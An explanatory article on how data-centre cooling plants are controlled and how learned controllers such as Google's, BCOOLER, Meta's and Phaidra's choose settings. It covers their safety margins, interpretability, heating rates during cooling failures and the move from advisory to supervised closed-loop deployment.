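# Learned Control of Data-Centre Cooling: Detecting, Explaining and Limiting Cascading Failures

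## How data centres are cooled and controlled

Data-centre cooling is the continuous removal of heat from buildings full of computer servers. Nearly all the electricity that servers draw turns into heat, which fans, pumps, refrigeration machines and outdoor heat exchangers must carry outside. In most data centres, a conventional controller runs this equipment using fixed rules and feedback loops that engineers write and tune. Some operators have given part of the work to a learned controller, which chooses its actions using a model trained on data.

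Learned control is attractive because it can save energy. Cooling has historically taken up to 40% of a data centre's electricity, according to *Hotter Than a Hot Tub* (Parker, 2026), an article for the chipmaker NVIDIA, so slightly better settings can save a lot of money. One concern is that the models are typically neural networks, whose decisions operators cannot interpret. Another is that cooling equipment reacts to a bad setting with further automatic actions. How serious these concerns are depends on how the plant is built and how long a hall can go without cooling.

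### From the chip to the outdoor air

*Estimating data center water use* (Masanet, 2026) explains cooling systems by following the heat, which is the easiest way to understand them. In an air-cooled hall, server fans pull cool air in at the front of each rack and push it out hot at the back. Racks stand front to front and back to back, creating alternating cold and hot aisles, which many operators close off with doors and panels to keep the two airstreams from mixing. The air warms by 6 °C to more than 22 °C as it passes through a server, according to NREL's *Best Practices Guide for Energy-Efficient Data Center Design*, a manual from a US government laboratory. The guide also gives the usual temperature limits, set by ASHRAE, the American society of heating and air-conditioning engineers. Air entering a server should be between 18 and 27 °C. Servers in the strictest class, A1, have an "allowable"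 range of 15 to 32 °C, but manufacturers test servers across that wider range for function, not reliability.

The hot air returns to an air handler, a large cabinet with a fan and a coil of pipe carrying chilled water. The water absorbs the heat and flows to a chiller, a refrigeration machine whose compressor moves the heat to a separate water circuit. Pumps send the water in that circuit to a cooling tower, usually on the roof, where it falls as spray through rising outdoor air. Some of the water evaporates, carrying the heat away, and the rest returns to the chiller. The heat therefore crosses three circuits in series (air, chilled water and tower water), and a stopped pump or fan in any of them interrupts the whole transfer unless a spare takes over.

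Air carries heat poorly, and AI racks produce too much heat for air alone to remove. *Modeling Liquid-Cooled Data Centers in EnergyPlus* (Ko, Sur and colleagues, 2026) gives the power of a traditional air-cooled rack as 7 to 10 kW and that of an AI rack as 30 to more than 100 kW. In AI racks, coolant flows through cold plates, which are metal blocks with internal channels that sit directly on the processors. A coolant distribution unit pumps the coolant around a closed loop and transfers its heat to the building's water through a heat exchanger. Equinix's *The Infrastructure Behind AI* (2026) describes a layout in which each rack has its own branch off the loop, with temperature and flow sensors and control valves. Air usually still cools the memory and other minor parts, although Parker reports that NVIDIA's Rubin generation has no fans.

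Rubin racks accept coolant at up to 45 °C and return it at about 55 °C, which is warm enough that the plant can often do without a chiller. A dry cooler, essentially a large outdoor radiator with fans, can cool a fluid to within about 5 °C of the outdoor air by Masanet's rule of thumb, so it can supply coolant at 45 °C when the outdoor air is no warmer than 40 °C. On hotter days a chiller has to start. Parker's article suggests that this might be 1% of the year in some climates, so a site there would have very few records of chiller operation to train a model on.

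### Who commands what

Control of all this equipment comes in layers. At the bottom, each device has a feedback loop that drives one measured quantity towards a setpoint, the target value that the device is told to reach. An air handler might have a setpoint of 20 °C for the air it supplies. If the air leaves at 22 °C, the loop opens the chilled-water valve further. The standard recipe for how much further is proportional-integral-derivative control, or PID:

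$$u(t) = K_p\,e(t) + K_i \int_0^t e(\tau)\,d\tau + K_d\,\frac{de(t)}{dt}$$

Here $e(t)$ is the error, the measured temperature minus the setpoint, and $u(t)$ is the command to the valve. The proportional term responds to the current error. The integral term adds up past error, so even a small offset is corrected if it persists. The derivative term responds to how fast the error is changing and damps overshoot. Engineers tune the three gains, $K_p$, $K_i$ and $K_d$, for each device. The loop responds slowly if the gains are too low, and the temperature swings above and below the setpoint if they are too high.

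*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that most data centres still rely on loops like this for each air-cooling unit, and that staff tune them by hand and run them conservatively. Each loop responds only to its own sensors, so neighbouring units can work against each other. NREL's guide describes one unit drying the air while the next humidifies it, even though both loops are working as designed.

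The control loops run on programmable logic controllers, which are small, rugged industrial computers wired directly to valves, motors and sensors, or on control panels that manufacturers build into big machines such as chillers. The trade publication Data Center Post reports that in some early coolant distribution units, the failure of a single valve, pump or logic controller can shut down a whole coolant loop.

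The level above them is the building management system, the on-site software that reads the sensors, raises alarms and passes commands to the equipment. A supervisory layer, either above this system or running as a program inside it, chooses the setpoints and which machines run. Conventional supervisory logic is a *sequence of operations*, a list of if-then rules. *Use of specialized controls packages can unlock cooling plant equipment efficiency*, from the trade magazine Consulting-Specifying Engineer, gives a typical sequence for a plant with two chillers. The lead chiller cools water to between about 7 and 9 °C, depending on the weather. If its load stays above 85% for ten minutes, the second chiller starts, along with its pumps and cooling tower.

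Starting a chiller is itself a slow procedure. ASHRAE (2021) publishes model sequences for chilled-water plants, and for one common pipe layout the steps are roughly these:

1. Order the running chillers to cut their output to 75% of the present load, and wait up to five minutes for them to comply.
2. Adjust the minimum flow through the bypass valve, and wait another minute for the loop to settle.
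3. Start the tower-water pump for the new chiller and wait 30 seconds.
4. Slowly open the valve that connects the new chiller to the chilled water.
5. Start the chiller once the valve is fully open, then lift the limit on the others.

A decision to add cooling can therefore reduce cooling for several minutes first. ASHRAE notes that many modern chillers don't need the first step, but advises engineers to keep it if unsure. The wait is there because, if the bypass valve opens quickly, the load on the running chillers drops suddenly and they may trip, that is, shut themselves down for protection. The hall could then lose a chiller when it needed an extra one, with the rest of the plant already reacting to the loss. This is a small example of a *cascade*, in which one action or fault triggers others, so that the effect becomes larger than the cause. It involves no machine learning, and engineers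 have long written their rules with this hazard in mind.

A learned controller usually replaces the supervisory layer and leaves the rest in place. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a learned controller that researchers from DeepMind, Google and the equipment maker Trane ran on the chiller plants of a university and a mixed-use commercial building. Its algorithm was similar to one that Google had used in its data centres. The controller sent recommended settings to the building management system, which ran its own safety checks and could alter the settings before passing them on. The existing control loops then adjusted the equipment to meet the settings. Some learned controllers also do the job of the local PID loops. The one that Zhan and colleagues put into a commercial data centre directly sets the fan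 speed and valve opening of each air-cooling unit, a total of 22 settings for a room with 11 units. Such a design can coordinate units that would otherwise work against each other, but it has one less layer between the model and the machinery.

Both systems use reinforcement learning, which trains a system to choose actions that earn a high total reward over time. The *state* is the information used to choose an action. In Luo and colleagues' system, it was 50 numbers (temperatures, flow rates, which machines were on), recorded every five minutes. The *action* was a set of 12 setpoints and on/off commands. The *reward* was the negative of the plant's energy use over each five-minute interval, so using less energy earned more. A *policy* maps states to actions, and training looks for the policy with the highest expected value of $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$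 and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Such a system can learn from a plant's records, but it needs another way to respect temperature limits because the energy reward does not include them.

In exchange, the operators lose the ability to read the rule. A controller is *opaque* when people can inspect its inputs, its outputs and every number inside it but still cannot say why it chose an action or what it would choose if conditions shifted a little. A sequence of operations is not opaque, since an engineer can point to the line about 85% load for ten minutes. Some products fall in between. Vendors already sell plant optimisers that adjust setpoints using equipment performance curves, and these tend to be proprietary, often with patented algorithms, according to Consulting-Specifying Engineer. Such a package is readable to its makers but not to the operator. With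 a neural network, having the code and the weights is not enough for anyone, including its makers, to explain its choices.

### How fast a hall warms

A bad decision matters more when there is less time to reverse it. The time available follows from a simple heat balance:

$$\frac{dT}{dt} = \frac{Q_{\text{produced}} - Q_{\text{removed}}}{C}$$

The rate of warming equals the heat the plant fails to remove each second, divided by the heat capacity $C$ of whatever absorbs it. For example, a hall with 1 MW of servers might contain 5,000 cubic metres of air, which weighs about 6,000 kg. Warming each kilogram by one degree takes about 1,000 joules, so $C$ is about 6 million joules per degree. If cooling stopped entirely, the servers would add a million joules of heat every second, and the air would warm by about a sixth of a degree per second, or 10 °C a minute. A hall that began at 22 °C would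 reach the 32 °C limit in about 60 seconds.

Real halls warm more slowly than this because server cases, racks, floors and walls also absorb heat. So does the water in the pipes, provided that pumps and fans still have power. A cubic metre of water stores about 3,500 times as much heat per degree as a cubic metre of air. But solid objects take time to absorb heat, so warming is fastest at the start. Lin, Zhang and VanGilder, in *Data Center Temperature Rise During a Cooling System Outage*, a 2013 white paper for the equipment maker Schneider Electric, estimate that the initial rate could easily be 5 °C a minute or more. In one of their simulations, the average room temperature rose from 28.4 to 34.7 °C in the first minute, then took four more minutes to reach 37.3 °C.

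Their main example traces a power cut in a 400 kW hall where batteries keep the servers running but not the cooling. Temperatures jump at once. After a minute, a generator starts the fans and pumps, and the cold water left in the pipes cools the room briefly before it warms too. The chiller needs 12 minutes to restart, by which time the room has peaked at about 41 °C, and the air stays above the 32 °C limit until about 17 minutes after the cut. If the chiller restarts in five minutes, the peak is nearer 37 °C. A tank with 4.9 cubic metres of chilled water would keep the hall within limits during the 12-minute restart, if the fans and pumps also have battery power.

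These are model results. Measurements are scarcer, and the best documented ones show much slower warming. In 2018 Tradat, Puvvadi and colleagues at Binghamton University deliberately stopped the blower of a cooling unit in a 215-square-metre laboratory while 242 servers ran at full load and gave off 88 kW. With the doors of the cold aisle shut, the air entering the most exposed servers took between 20 and 40 minutes, depending on the server model, to warm from the 15 °C supply temperature to 27 °C, or roughly 0.3 to 0.6 °C a minute. When the team opened the doors five minutes into the failure, it took 9 to 14 minutes. Warming was slower with the doors shut because the servers drew cold air from under the floor and through the stopped unit, past its cold coil.

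Those 40 minutes should not be treated as typical, because only a blower failed, the load was light, and cold stored in the floor and the coil slowed the warming considerably. If the laboratory's ceiling was about 3 metres high and all the heat had gone into the air, the air would have warmed by about 7 °C a minute. Stored cold and other losses therefore cut the rate to a tenth of that or less. The experiment also showed that a server's built-in sensors can mislead. In one server model, the built-in inlet sensor showed 27 °C after six minutes, while a separate sensor in front of the machine took 40, because hot air circulating inside the case warmed the built-in sensor. Opening the doors appeared to help according to that sensor, but the processor temperatures showed that it made things worse. Any controller that relied on the built-in readings would have got the effect of opening the doors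 wrong, whether its rules were learned or written by hand.

Keeping this margin conflicts with saving energy. Lin and colleagues cite an estimate that each degree added to the chilled-water setpoint saves about 3.5% of the chiller's power, so a reward for low energy use pushes temperatures up and reduces the margin. Temperature seems to have only a small effect on how long servers take to overheat, though, and the amount of heat per rack matters far more. Upsite's *Understanding the Relationship between Uptime and IT Intake Temperatures* cites figures from a Dell paper which suggest that, at a moderate load of 150 watts per square foot, lowering the supply air from 25 to 18 °C adds only about 45 seconds before servers reach 35 °C.

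That is bad news for liquid-cooled AI racks, which put out ten times the heat of an ordinary rack and have no roomful of air to absorb it. *Job Class Thermal Intent Aware Liquid Cooling Allocation for AI Data Centers* (2026) writes the balance for one such rack as

$$C\,\frac{dT}{dt} = Q - \frac{T - T_a}{R} - \gamma\,\dot m\,(T - T_{\text{in}})$$

where $T_a$ is the temperature of the room and $R$ the resistance to heat leaking out through the chassis, $\dot m$ is the coolant flow, $T_{\text{in}}$ is the temperature at which coolant arrives, and $\gamma$ (no relation to the discount factor above) converts flow into heat removal. If the flow stops, the last term vanishes and only the leak through the chassis is left. In the modelled plant, six racks share one coolant distribution unit with a cap on total flow, so once the pumps reach that cap, extra coolant for one rack has to come from the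 others.

Measured heating rates for production AI racks are hard to find, so they have to be estimated by calculation. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026), a design study for computing in space, considers a 25 kg module that produces 5 kW of heat. Without coolant, the module warms by 0.4 °C a second and uses up a 25 °C margin in about a minute. The same calculation applies to racks on the ground. The average rack in Lin and colleagues' example weighs 545 kg and gives off 4 kW. Using the space study's figure for heat capacity, its metal would warm by just under 1 °C a minute. At 100 kW the same rack would warm by 22 °C a minute, and a rack three times as heavy would still warm by 7 °C a minute.

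These sums assume that heat spreads evenly through the metal, but in practice the chips get hot first. Vertiv's *Why your liquid cooling investment needs dedicated power protection* says that a high-power chip can reach its limit in under a second once the pumps stop. Vertiv sells backup power and so has an interest in this claim, but it doesn't contradict the slower figures, because a chip and the thin film of coolant above it store very little heat compared with a whole rack. The heat load is also less steady than it used to be. In Malik's Bloomberg report, *AI data centres' volatile power demand strains equipment, threatens grids*, the head of a power company describes gigawatt sites where half the load can switch on and off every few seconds. The report lists cooling systems among the equipment that malfunctions or wears out early under such swings.

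A supervisory controller is too slow for any of this. Luo and colleagues' system took a reading every five minutes, and Zhan and colleagues' every two to five, so a dense rack could lose its coolant and overheat between readings. The time available for a safe handover to another controller shrinks in the same way. The space study concludes that hardware has to cut the power within a few seconds, because even moving the computing work to another machine would take too long to save the chips.

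## How a learned controller chooses its settings

Luo and colleagues published almost every step of how their chiller-plant controller, BCOOLER, makes decisions, so its decisions are unusually easy to follow. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) outlines the related Google controller. Every five minutes, that controller feeds a snapshot of thousands of sensors into neural networks, which predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use. It then discards any action whose prediction has low confidence. BCOOLER works in much the same way but must coordinate several chillers and respect many more limits.

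BCOOLER chooses settings by search and uses its neural networks only to predict what a given group of settings would do. Every five minutes, the controller lists about 100,000 possible groups of settings, predicts the effect of each over the next 15 minutes, discards those that might break a limit, and normally sends the remaining group with the lowest predicted energy use.

### What the networks predict

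Each network takes in 50 sensor readings, which the team picked from 176, and the 12 proposed settings. In one of the buildings, the settings were a water temperature for each of three chillers, the number of chillers, towers and pumps to run, the temperature and flow of the tower water, the pressure in the chilled-water loop, and two settings for "free cooling", in which cold weather lets the plant run without its compressors. The network predicts energy use and 24 readings that must stay within limits, such as the temperature of the water the plant supplies.

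The team trained the networks to predict, from each five-minute record, what happened over the next 15 minutes. The target for energy is the plant's average power over that period. For a reading with an upper limit, the target is the highest value it reached, and for a reading with a lower limit, the lowest. The networks therefore learn to forecast the worst value of each of these readings, which determines whether it stays within its limit.

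The forecast covers only fifteen minutes, or three readings, so it misses any harm that takes longer to appear. For this reason, the networks do not decide how many chillers run. A chiller in these plants must not switch on and off more than once every two hours, so turning one off is safe only if the others can cope for the next two hours. BCOOLER makes this decision using conventional rules that the team wrote from engineering knowledge and past data.

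The networks are small by current standards. Judging by their published dimensions, the ten that BCOOLER uses have roughly 800,000 weights each, or about 8 million in total. Training data is also scarce, at about 10,000 examples a month. The team retrained the networks every day, so the controller changed slightly each time. Early versions of the networks ignored the 12 settings and predicted from the sensor readings alone, which the team had to correct by hand.

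### Ten networks instead of one

The ten networks form an ensemble. They have the same structure and learn from the same data, but each starts from different random weights and receives the data in a different order, so they end up slightly different. For any candidate, the controller calculates the mean and standard deviation of their predictions $f_1,\dots,f_K$, here with $K = 10$:

$$\mu = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f_k \qquad\qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(f_k-\mu)^2}$$

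The mean of the ten networks' outputs is the prediction, and their standard deviation, $\sigma$, measures its uncertainty. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) proposed this method as a simpler alternative to Bayesian neural networks, which require computationally demanding changes to training. The networks should make similar predictions where the records contain many similar cases, because they have all been trained on those cases. Where the records contain few, the data constrain the networks less, so their predictions vary more and $\sigma$ grows.

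### One decision, step by step

Every five minutes, BCOOLER goes through these steps and has about a minute to finish them:

1. **List candidates.** For each adjustable setting, the controller samples values around the current one, most of them close to it and a few further away. It combines these with the on/off choices and drops any combination that breaks one of 59 constraints on the actions themselves. Even a coarse grid would give about 10 million combinations without these constraints. With them there are about 100,000, and if there are more, the controller keeps a random selection of roughly that size.
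2. **Predict.** Each of the ten networks makes 25 predictions for every candidate, or about 25 million predictions in all.
3. **Filter.** A candidate survives only if $\mu_c + \alpha\,\sigma_c \le u$ for every constrained reading $c$ with an upper limit $u$. For a lower limit the margin is on the other side. The team set $\alpha$ to 1.
4. **Score.** Each survivor gets the score $-\mu_E - \alpha\,\sigma_E$, where $E$ is energy use. Cheap settings score well, and settings whose cost is uncertain lose points.
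5. **Choose.** In 95% of decisions the controller sends the candidate with the highest score. In the other 5% it explores.

The controller can guarantee that it meets the 59 action constraints, but not that readings stay within their 24 limits. If an action constraint caps a chiller's temperature setpoint, for example, the controller can meet it by never sending a higher value. Whether a reading stays within its limit depends on how the plant responds, so the filter is only as reliable as the networks' predictions.

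An example with invented numbers shows how the filter and the score interact. Suppose the supplied water must not exceed 45 °F (7.2 °C) and three candidates remain after step 1.

| Candidate | Warmest water, °F | Mean + σ | Result | Power, kW | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 44.2 ± 0.5 | 44.7 | passes | 410 ± 15 | −425 |
| B | 43.9 ± 1.4 | 45.3 | fails | 385 ± 20 | none |
| C | 44.0 ± 0.6 | 44.6 | passes | 400 ± 40 | −440 |

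B has the coolest predicted water and the lowest predicted power, but the networks' predictions of its water temperature differ too much for it to pass the filter. C's predicted power is 10 kW lower than A's, but the networks' power predictions differ more for C than for A, so A has the better score and the controller sends A.

When the controller explores, it scores the candidates that passed the filter by $-\mu_E + \alpha\,\sigma_E$, so uncertainty now raises a candidate's score instead of lowering it. A scores −395 and C scores −360. The controller then picks at random, with each candidate's probability proportional to $e^{\beta \times \text{score}}$. With the published $\beta$ of 0.01 and scores in kilowatts, C would have a 59% chance. At one decision every five minutes, the controller explores about 14 times a day, which gives the networks data on settings it would otherwise rarely try.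 Exploratory choices pass through the same filter as all the others, so the controller deliberately risks using more energy but doesn't deliberately risk breaching the limits.

An engineer who has the predictions on file can follow much of this. They would show that B missed the water temperature limit by 0.3 °F once the margin was added. The constraints are written as inequalities, though some are hard to follow, such as one that caps a temperature using nested minimums and maximums of six other quantities. The rules for the number of chillers are also readable. Nobody can tell why the networks predicted 43.9 °F for B, or why their predictions differed. If no candidate passes the filter, BCOOLER hands control to the building's ordinary sequence of operations.

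### How much the safety margin is worth

The margin $\alpha\sigma$ does not provide a statistical guarantee. If the prediction errors followed a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, setting $\alpha$ to 1 would still admit candidates with up to a 16% chance of breaking a given limit. But $\sigma$ measures how much the networks' predictions differ from each other, which can be much less than their error. It also leaves out events that cannot be predicted from the inputs, such as a sudden change in load.

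Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* that an ensemble of networks standing in for an engineering simulation never explicitly compares a new input with its training data. It flags an unfamiliar case only if its members happen to give different predictions for it. If the members have learned nearly the same thing, the estimated uncertainty will be small even when all of them are wrong. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues did find higher uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs, but they tested on standard benchmarks, not chiller plants.

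A theoretical paper, *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026), proves under stated assumptions that if training determines the networks' predictions, their disagreement shrinks below the true uncertainty. If it doesn't, the disagreement is noise left over from the random starting weights, and a choice in the training procedure sets its scale. Real ensembles fall between these cases. For BCOOLER, this would mean that $\alpha = 1$ has no fixed meaning, because training differently on the same plant data could produce a wider or narrower margin.

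Even so, a controller that ignores uncertainty can do much worse. *Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Offline Reinforcement Learning with Online Action Selection* (2026) tested a similar penalty on a simulated chemical reactor. Without the penalty, 13 of 15 runs failed. In those runs the controller raised the coolant temperature to its upper bound of 400 K, where the model had no useful data and returned its default prediction, and the reactor overheated to more than 550 K. With a penalty of three standard deviations, none of the 15 runs failed. A search through many candidates tends to select those whose value the model overestimates, so the search needs some constraint. The reactor study calculated uncertainty with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty rises with distance from the data, so its result is better evidence for the penalty than for ensembles.

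### Learning a policy from old records

Zhan and colleagues built a controller for their air-cooling units with a policy network, which turns sensor readings directly into fan speeds and valve openings, without a list of candidates. They trained it offline, from a fixed set of records and without trying anything out on the live plant. The records covered 20 months in one server room (about 180,000 samples) and 15 months in another (about 140,000).

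The reward for each step is

$$r = r_0 - w_1\sum_m f_m^3 - w_2\sum_n \ln\left(1+e^{T_n-\rho_T}\right) - w_3\sum_m o_m - w_4\sum_m \ln\left(1+e^{L_m-\rho_L}\right)$$

Here $f_m$ is the fan speed of unit $m$ and $o_m$ is its valve opening. The fan speed is cubed because fan power grows with the cube of speed. $T_n$ is the temperature at sensor $n$ in a cold aisle, and $L_m$ is the temperature of the air leaving unit $m$. Their thresholds are $\rho_T$ and $\rho_L$. The constant $r_0$ only keeps the reward positive. The logarithms act as soft limits. With temperatures in degrees, the penalty is about 0.05 at three degrees below the threshold, 0.7 at the threshold and 3 at three degrees above it.

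This design therefore penalises high temperature, but a large enough energy saving could in principle outweigh the penalty for a warm aisle. BCOOLER would reject the same action if it predicted a breach. Luo and colleagues had considered penalties but found it very hard to get specific values for them. Zhan and colleagues avoided that problem by scaling the terms to a similar size in the historical data. On a 22-server testbed, they multiplied the weight on cold-aisle temperature by five and by ten. The aisle stayed below its threshold every time and energy use changed little. These results are reassuring about normal operation, but they cannot show how the policy would trade energy against heat during a fault.

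Learning from old records has a well-known weakness. Training estimates the long-run reward of each action, and for actions that the records never contain, the estimate can be far too high. The policy then learns to prefer those actions. The team used two defences. One is a term in the training objective, which for each recorded state $s$ and action $a$ asks the policy $\pi$ to maximise

$$\lambda\,Q(s,\pi(s)) - \big(\pi(s)-a\big)^2 - \ell_{\text{sym}}$$

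$Q$ is the estimated long-run reward, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The squared term pulls the policy towards what the old controller did in that state. The last term, $\ell_{\text{sym}}$, comes from the second defence, a network that models the physics of the room.

This second network represents the room as a graph whose nodes are cooling units and sensors. Engineers link each sensor to its neighbours and to the units that affect it. The network learns to predict one step forward in time and, separately, one step back, and $\ell_{\text{sym}}$ penalises any mismatch between the two. The team calls this agreement time-reversal symmetry. Warm and cold air do not separate once mixed, so the condition makes most sense as a consistency check. A model that has learned how the room behaves should be able to reverse its own predicted step. In tests, removing either the graph or the symmetry condition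 made predictions worse, especially several steps ahead.

The controller sends the average of the policy's latest output and its previous four. If the policy's fan-speed output changes suddenly, only a fifth of the change is sent immediately, and the full change takes 20 minutes. One bad output can therefore do little harm, but the controller is equally slow to carry out a correct emergency response. The team retrains the policy every few months, so it is a more stable subject for study than BCOOLER.

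The learned controller is also harder to interpret. The reward is one line of algebra and the graph is a map of the room, so engineers can check what the designers asked for. But the policy computes 22 settings from about 80 readings in one pass, and it produces no list of rejected alternatives and no temperature forecast. An engineer could run the physics model alongside it to forecast the likely result of a decision, but that wouldn't explain why the policy made it.

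### Learning in a simulator

A simulator lets a controller make mistakes without harming a real plant. Meta trained its controller this way for data centres that cool servers with outdoor air. The controller sets one number, the amount of air the supply fans should deliver. During training, the system starts from a real historical state, tries many airflow values and uses the simulator to predict the next state and the reward for each. It collects the pairs of state and action with the best rewards, and the policy network learns to imitate them.

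Meta's simulator is a physics-based model of the building. Engineers give it the geometry, construction materials and fan efficiencies, and it solves differential equations to find the temperatures, air pressures and energy use for a given weather record and server load. The policy can therefore train on heatwaves or load spikes that the site has never had. Meta also expects the simulator to allow fast deployment in new buildings, which have no records to learn from.

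The drawback is that any errors in the simulator carry over to the policy. Zhan and colleagues chose to train on records because they think accurate simulators of server rooms are too hard to build and calibrate, and that policies trained in simulators rarely work in real halls. Meta's simulator-trained controller has been in a live pilot since 2021, which is evidence against the strongest form of that view. But it sets one airflow value for a building with known physics, while Zhan and colleagues' controller sets 22 values in a room where the airflow between racks matters a great deal.

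Engineers can inspect the equations in Meta's simulator, so they can replay a decision with a different airflow and compare the results. The controller has only one output, so they can also easily plot the learned setpoint against the one the old rules would have chosen, as Meta does for a sample week. But the policy network that turns sensor readings into that setpoint is as opaque as the others.

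### Planning ahead with a linear model

An older design gives up some predictive power and is much easier to read. In 2018, Lazic, Lu and colleagues, in *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, described a controller for the fans and water valves on a Google server floor. Model-predictive control uses a model to plan a series of actions, carries out only the first and then plans again from the new readings. The model here was linear:

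$$x[t] = \sum_{k=1}^{5} A_k\,x[t-k] + \sum_{k=1}^{5} B_k\,u[t-k] + C\,d[t-1]$$

The vector $x$ holds temperatures and air pressures, $u$ holds fan speeds and valve openings, and $d$ holds the servers' power and the temperature of the incoming water, which the controller cannot change. Each step is 30 seconds, so the model uses data from the previous two and a half minutes.

The controller started with no model of the floor. For three hours it moved every fan and valve at random, in small steps and within a range that past data had shown to be safe, and it fitted the matrices $A_k$, $B_k$ and $C$ to the results. The team also fitted a model to a week of ordinary operating records. This model had 56 times as much data but produced a less efficient controller, because the old control loops had held conditions so steady that the records contained little information about what happens when a fan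 changes speed. BCOOLER's 5% exploration serves the same purpose as the random moves.

To choose its actions, the controller minimises a cost over the next $L$ steps:

$$\sum_{\tau}\sum_i\left[\sum_s q_s\big(x_i^s[\tau]-x^s_{\text{target}}\big)^2 + \sum_c r_c\big(u_i^c[\tau]-u^c_{\min}\big)^2\right]$$

The first part penalises temperatures and pressures that stray from their targets at any unit $i$, and the second penalises running fans and valves above the minimum. The weights $q_s$ and $r_c$ set the balance between the two. Each control has fixed limits on its value and on how fast it may change. The controller recalculates the plan, which has about 1,200 variables, every 30 seconds so that it can correct for model errors before they build up.

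Each entry in these matrices is the estimated effect of one quantity on another. An engineer can look up how much a faster fan should cool a given sensor half a minute later, and can reject a coefficient that makes no physical sense. The team also limited each prediction to the effects of nearby equipment, so the predicted temperature of the air leaving a unit depends on five quantities at that unit. A plan with 1,200 variables is too large to take in at a glance, but a person can check the arithmetic behind each part. However, a straight-line approximation holds only near the conditions in which the controller learned it. The team suggested that a neural network might predict better, but would probably need more than a few hours of exploration.

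BCOOLER resembles Lazic and colleagues' controller more than the label "reinforcement learning" suggests. Both predict the effects of actions over a short period and search for the best, though BCOOLER evaluates a single action while Lazic and colleagues' controller plans a sequence. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts BCOOLER as reinforcement learning but leaves out Google's own data-centre controller, because no public primary source shows that it is not predictive control. For anyone checking such a system, the form of the model matters more than the label, because a neural network in the same planning loop would be opaque.

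### Acting before the coolant warms

Liquid-cooled AI racks give all these designs little time to react, and one response is to change what the controller measures. A feedback loop acts only after a temperature has risen, whereas feed-forward control measures the cause of the rise and acts on it immediately. *Orchestrating AI factory cooling at gigawatt scale* (2026), from Phaidra, which sells learned controllers, describes this as using leading indicators instead of lagging ones. A rack's electrical power is a good leading indicator because a power meter registers a jump in heat output before the coolant warms.

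The flow that a rack needs follows from its power $P$:

$$\dot m = \frac{P}{c\,\Delta T}$$

where $c$ is the heat capacity of the coolant and $\Delta T$ is how much it warms on its way through. For water that warms by 10 °C, a rack at 50 kW needs about 1.2 kg a second and a rack at 100 kW about 2.4. A controller that sees the power double can double the flow at once.

*Job Class Thermal Intent Aware Liquid Cooling Allocation for AI Data Centers* acts even earlier. It uses the notice that the job scheduler gives 20 to 60 seconds before a computing job starts. The flow command for a rack is

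$$\dot m = \dot m_{\min} + g\,D + k\,(T - T_{\text{target}})$$

with $D$ the expected heat in watts, $g$ a factor that converts heat into flow, and the last term a feedback correction. A training job on four processors at 400 watts each gives a $D$ of 1,600 watts. With the published values this adds 0.24 kg a second to a minimum flow of 0.03, and if the rack is already 2 °C too warm, the correction adds another 0.036. Jobs that serve live users count for one and a half times their real heat, which gives them priority when coolant is short.

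An engineer can read all of this, since people wrote the formula and a search over simulated runs only tuned $g$ and $k$. In simulation, racks spent 19% of the time above the temperature at which processors slow down, compared with 45% under ordinary feedback. A plant that overheats 45% of the time is in serious trouble, so the result supports the idea of early notice but is a poor guide to the benefit in a real hall.

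The learned version replaces the formula with a trained policy. In March, Phaidra (2026) announced such a controller, developed with NVIDIA and the cloud company CoreWeave. It reads rack power and sends new setpoints to the coolant distribution unit before the heat has fully reached the coolant. Phaidra says that ordinary control loops have a delay of three to five minutes, while its own system has a delay of under ten seconds. These are a vendor's figures, but a shorter delay is what one would expect from the physics. Phaidra's *Creating AI agents for gigawatt-scale AI factories with NVIDIA Omniverse DSX Blueprint* (2025) describes how the policy learned first in a digital twin of an NVIDIA computing cluster, then for several more hours on the live system. The announcements do not give the controller's reward, its limits or the form of its policy, so an outsider can infer only that more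 power should lead to more cooling.

In *LC-Opt*, Naug, Guillen and colleagues (2025) trained controllers in a digital twin of the cooling system of Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the US. Each cabinet splits its coolant between groups of servers, and ideally each valve would open in proportion to its group's heat. The team expected a controller to have great difficulty discovering this rule from a reward based on temperature alone, so they gave it each group's heat as an input and split the network's output in two. One part sets the coolant temperature and pump flow, and the other divides the flow between the valves in shares that always add up to one. The team also trained decision trees, which are branching lists of yes-or-no tests, to imitate the finished policies. A person can follow a tree's tests, but the tree explains the original network only where the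 two give the same command.

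## Where learned controllers run and what trials have measured

Most proposed methods for controlling data-centre energy use have not been tested in a working data centre. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (Ullah, Begum and Ullah, 2026) reviews 28 studies that propose a way to control cooling or schedule computing work. Eighteen tested their method only in simulation or on replayed records, two used a testbed or field site, and three had results from a production data centre. One person sorted the studies from their abstracts, so the counts are approximate, and the review misses systems that companies run but have not published. Almost all the production evidence is about cooling, and most of it comes from the operators themselves.

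Deployments differ in how much they let the software do. In some, the software only recommends settings, and a person decides whether to enter them. In closed-loop control, the software sends its settings to the plant without anyone approving them. Supervised control usually means a closed loop that operators watch and can switch off. The difference between the last two depends on how closely people are watching, which published accounts mostly leave out.

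### From advice to direct control

In 2016, Google's system only recommended cooling settings, and operators checked and applied them. Gamble and Gao report that the operators learned from the system, for instance to spread the cooling load over more machines. But applying the recommendations took too much effort, and the operators asked whether the software could do it itself. By 2018, the system was controlling the cooling in several data centres under supervision.

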